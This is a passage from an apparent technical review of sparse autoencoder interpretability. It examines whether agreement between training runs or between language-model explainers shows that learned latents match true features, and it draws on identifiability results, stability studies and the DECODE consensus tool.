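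They also cite a theorem about data that k active latents can reconstruct exactly. If different combinations of k active latents always produce different activations, any two sets of directions that fit enough data must be the same, apart from their order and scale. The true directions would be one such set, so sets that agree with each other would also match the true directions. With d latents, the theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of k·C(d, k)² activations, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from d. With 16,384 latents and only two active at once, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ activations. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which autoencoders trained on language models don't achieve.

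### Similar benchmark scores, different latents

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that behave alike also contain the same latents. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using SAEBench and Paulo and Belrose's matching rule.

For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, those trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally had reconstruction results very close to those of one trained on 500 million. Single-latent probing results were close even with 5 million. The share of latents matching those of the 500-million-token autoencoder was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Two autoencoders can therefore do similarly well on these benchmarks with mostly different latents, so a good score does not identify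 a particular set of directions.

The figure of 29% is not unusually low, because Paulo and Belrose found that even two runs with the same amount of data shared only 30% or 42% of their latents. The figures may even be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both autoencoders, such as 2782 and 2782. With tens of thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. One of these two pairs had an average cosine below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, so its latents may have been matched only because of the shared starting weights.

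### When runs agree on the wrong direction

A short calculation shows what agreement between runs measures. Suppose two runs each learn a direction that has a cosine of c with the true feature f. Each direction is then a mixture of the feature and an error:

d₁ = c f + √(1 − c²) e₁

d₂ = c f + √(1 − c²) e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ have length 1 and are perpendicular to f. The cosine between the two learned directions is

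cos(d₁, d₂) = c² + (1 − c²) cos(e₁, e₂)

If the errors are unrelated, the second term is about zero and the agreement is c². Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the feature then have a cosine of only 0.64 with each other, so they would fail a cut-off of 0.7 even though both are fairly close to the feature. If the errors are identical, the agreement is 1, however far both latents are from the feature.

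Different runs are likely to make the same error when the training objective causes it. In the example of dogs and poodles, every run that finds the best solution will learn the merged diagonal latent, so the runs will agree perfectly on the wrong direction for "poodle". Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, runs will converge on the same latents if several conditions hold, including that all the best solutions have the same features. But these latents are the ones that minimise the loss, and they may include merged features.

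Shared data can have the same effect. Lee, Liu and colleagues (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, 2026) imagine training texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that fires on these people could represent either "doctor" or "male". Training again on the same texts would not show which one, and several explainers could all choose "doctor". The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that finding the same feature across runs does not by itself validate its meaning.

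Agreement between runs also fails to rank autoencoder designs consistently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of other runs had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was 0.7 or more. On GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable for the standard L1 design and 52% for TopK. But on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that TopK runs agreed more than standard ones, perhaps because their standard autoencoders had more latents that rarely fired. Although the standard design was more stable than TopK on GPT-2, it had the lowest MCC of the five designs in the SynthSAEBench table.

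Agreement distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, a test that automated interpretability scores failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the autoencoder's training procedure alone is unlikely to explain the stable latents in the trained network.

### When runs disagree about real features

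Runs can also differ when every latent is correct. Suppose a network has 16,384 features, and each run finds a random 4,096 of them perfectly. Two runs would share 25% of their latents on average. Real runs are more likely to find common features, so they should overlap more on those and less on rare ones, as Song and colleagues found. A large pool of rare features could explain why so many of Paulo and Belrose's latents remained unmatched across nine runs. But latents that fit noise would remain unmatched too, so overlap alone can't distinguish rare features from noise.

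Spare latents are another cause of disagreement between runs. When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 planted features, the MCC with the planted features counted only the 80 best-matching latents, while the MCC between runs counted all 160. Two runs could therefore find nearly every planted feature and still differ in their other 80 latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied disagreement more closely with 96 TopK runs on GPT-2. About 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The directions of these unstable latents differed between runs, but together they filled much the same region of activation space. To see how this could happen, the researchers planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them crowded into a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run and closely matched the planted directions, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about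 a quarter of the time and matched poorly. The runs had found the plane but divided it up differently, so their latents differed even though the planted features existed. Disagreement here was a good reason to distrust the individual latents, but not to conclude that there were no features to find.

Unstable latents contributed little to the network's overall performance. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Stable latents fired only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so the difference in frequency doesn't explain this. A latent that matters a great deal in a few unusual texts could still have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

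The amount of disagreement also depends on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which latents would be stable with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. Researchers could use these statistics to find stable latents without training many autoencoders, but they can't use them to show that those latents are true features.

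### Agreement between explainers

The same problem arises when language models describe latents and then score the descriptions. In *DECODE* (November 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues call this a "self-referential validation loop". Their visual tool of the same name brings people back into the process and uses agreement between explainers as a proxy for reliability. The approach comes from qualitative research, where several people often code the same interview and compare results.

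Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each describe a latent. A program splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If an explainer wrote p phrases, each has a weight of 1/p. With three explainers, the consensus score is

S = ⅓ Σₖ [(nₖ − 1) / 2] · Wₖ

where nₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k and Wₖ is the total weight of that group's phrases. Suppose one explainer writes "baseball" and "sports statistics", another writes "baseball", and the third writes "cricket". The baseball group has two explainers and a weight of ½ + 1 = 1.5, so it contributes ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. The other groups have one explainer each and contribute nothing. The consensus is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. If all three had written only "baseball", it would be 1.

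The agreement score would also be 1 if the latent really fired on "inning" and "innings" and all three explainers had reasonably guessed "baseball". Because explainers may share biases, Kim and colleagues add fuzzing, detection and a score that compares the meanings of the description and the texts. These scores are not fully independent either. Llama writes one of the descriptions and also does the scoring for fuzzing and detection. The texts that don't activate the latent are a random sample, which would rarely reveal that "baseball" is too broad.

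Three interpretability researchers used DECODE to classify 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B. Three categories covered latents whose descriptions were good, missed a pattern in the wording, or missed the context. The other two covered latents with no coherent pattern and pairs of latents that split a concept arbitrarily. Each researcher spent about two hours assigning 138 to 168 labels by hand, and a classifier extended these judgments to the other latents. In all three sets of results, 45–51% of the latents were well described and most of the rest had no coherent pattern.

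To check the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of the 233 latents that at least one researcher had assigned to a final category by hand. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. Automatic rules based on score thresholds scored 0.36, and each researcher's labels, including those from their classifiers, scored between 0.37 and 0.41. Combining all three researchers' labels raised the score to 0.62.

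Little of that improvement came from agreement. Majority voting corrected a net 9 labels, while replacing the classifiers' labels with a researcher's hand-assigned ones corrected a net 158. The researchers' hand-assigned labels had already scored 0.60 to 0.65. The result therefore supports having people inspect more latents, but it is little evidence that consensus makes a judgment more accurate. The comparison also doesn't test whether a high consensus score between explainers predicts a correct description.

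The reference labels were not independent of language models. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each latent and gave its reasons. One of the paper's authors also labelled the latents, then consulted Claude's reasons before choosing the final labels. Kim and colleagues describe these labels as a standard for comparison, not as ground truth.

The consensus display also influenced one of the researchers, who read it before looking at the texts. For one latent, the display suggested "missing". The researcher searched the texts for that idea, found few examples and marked the description as inadequate. After noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", the researcher reversed the decision. The same researcher reversed two other labels in a similar way. The two researchers who formed their own view of the texts first did not show this pattern, and Kim and colleagues recommend doing so before reading the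 display.

Some faults can't be found by examining one latent at a time, however many explainers do so. For example, one latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The descriptions of both were accurate, and a researcher recognised the arbitrary split only by comparing the two latents.
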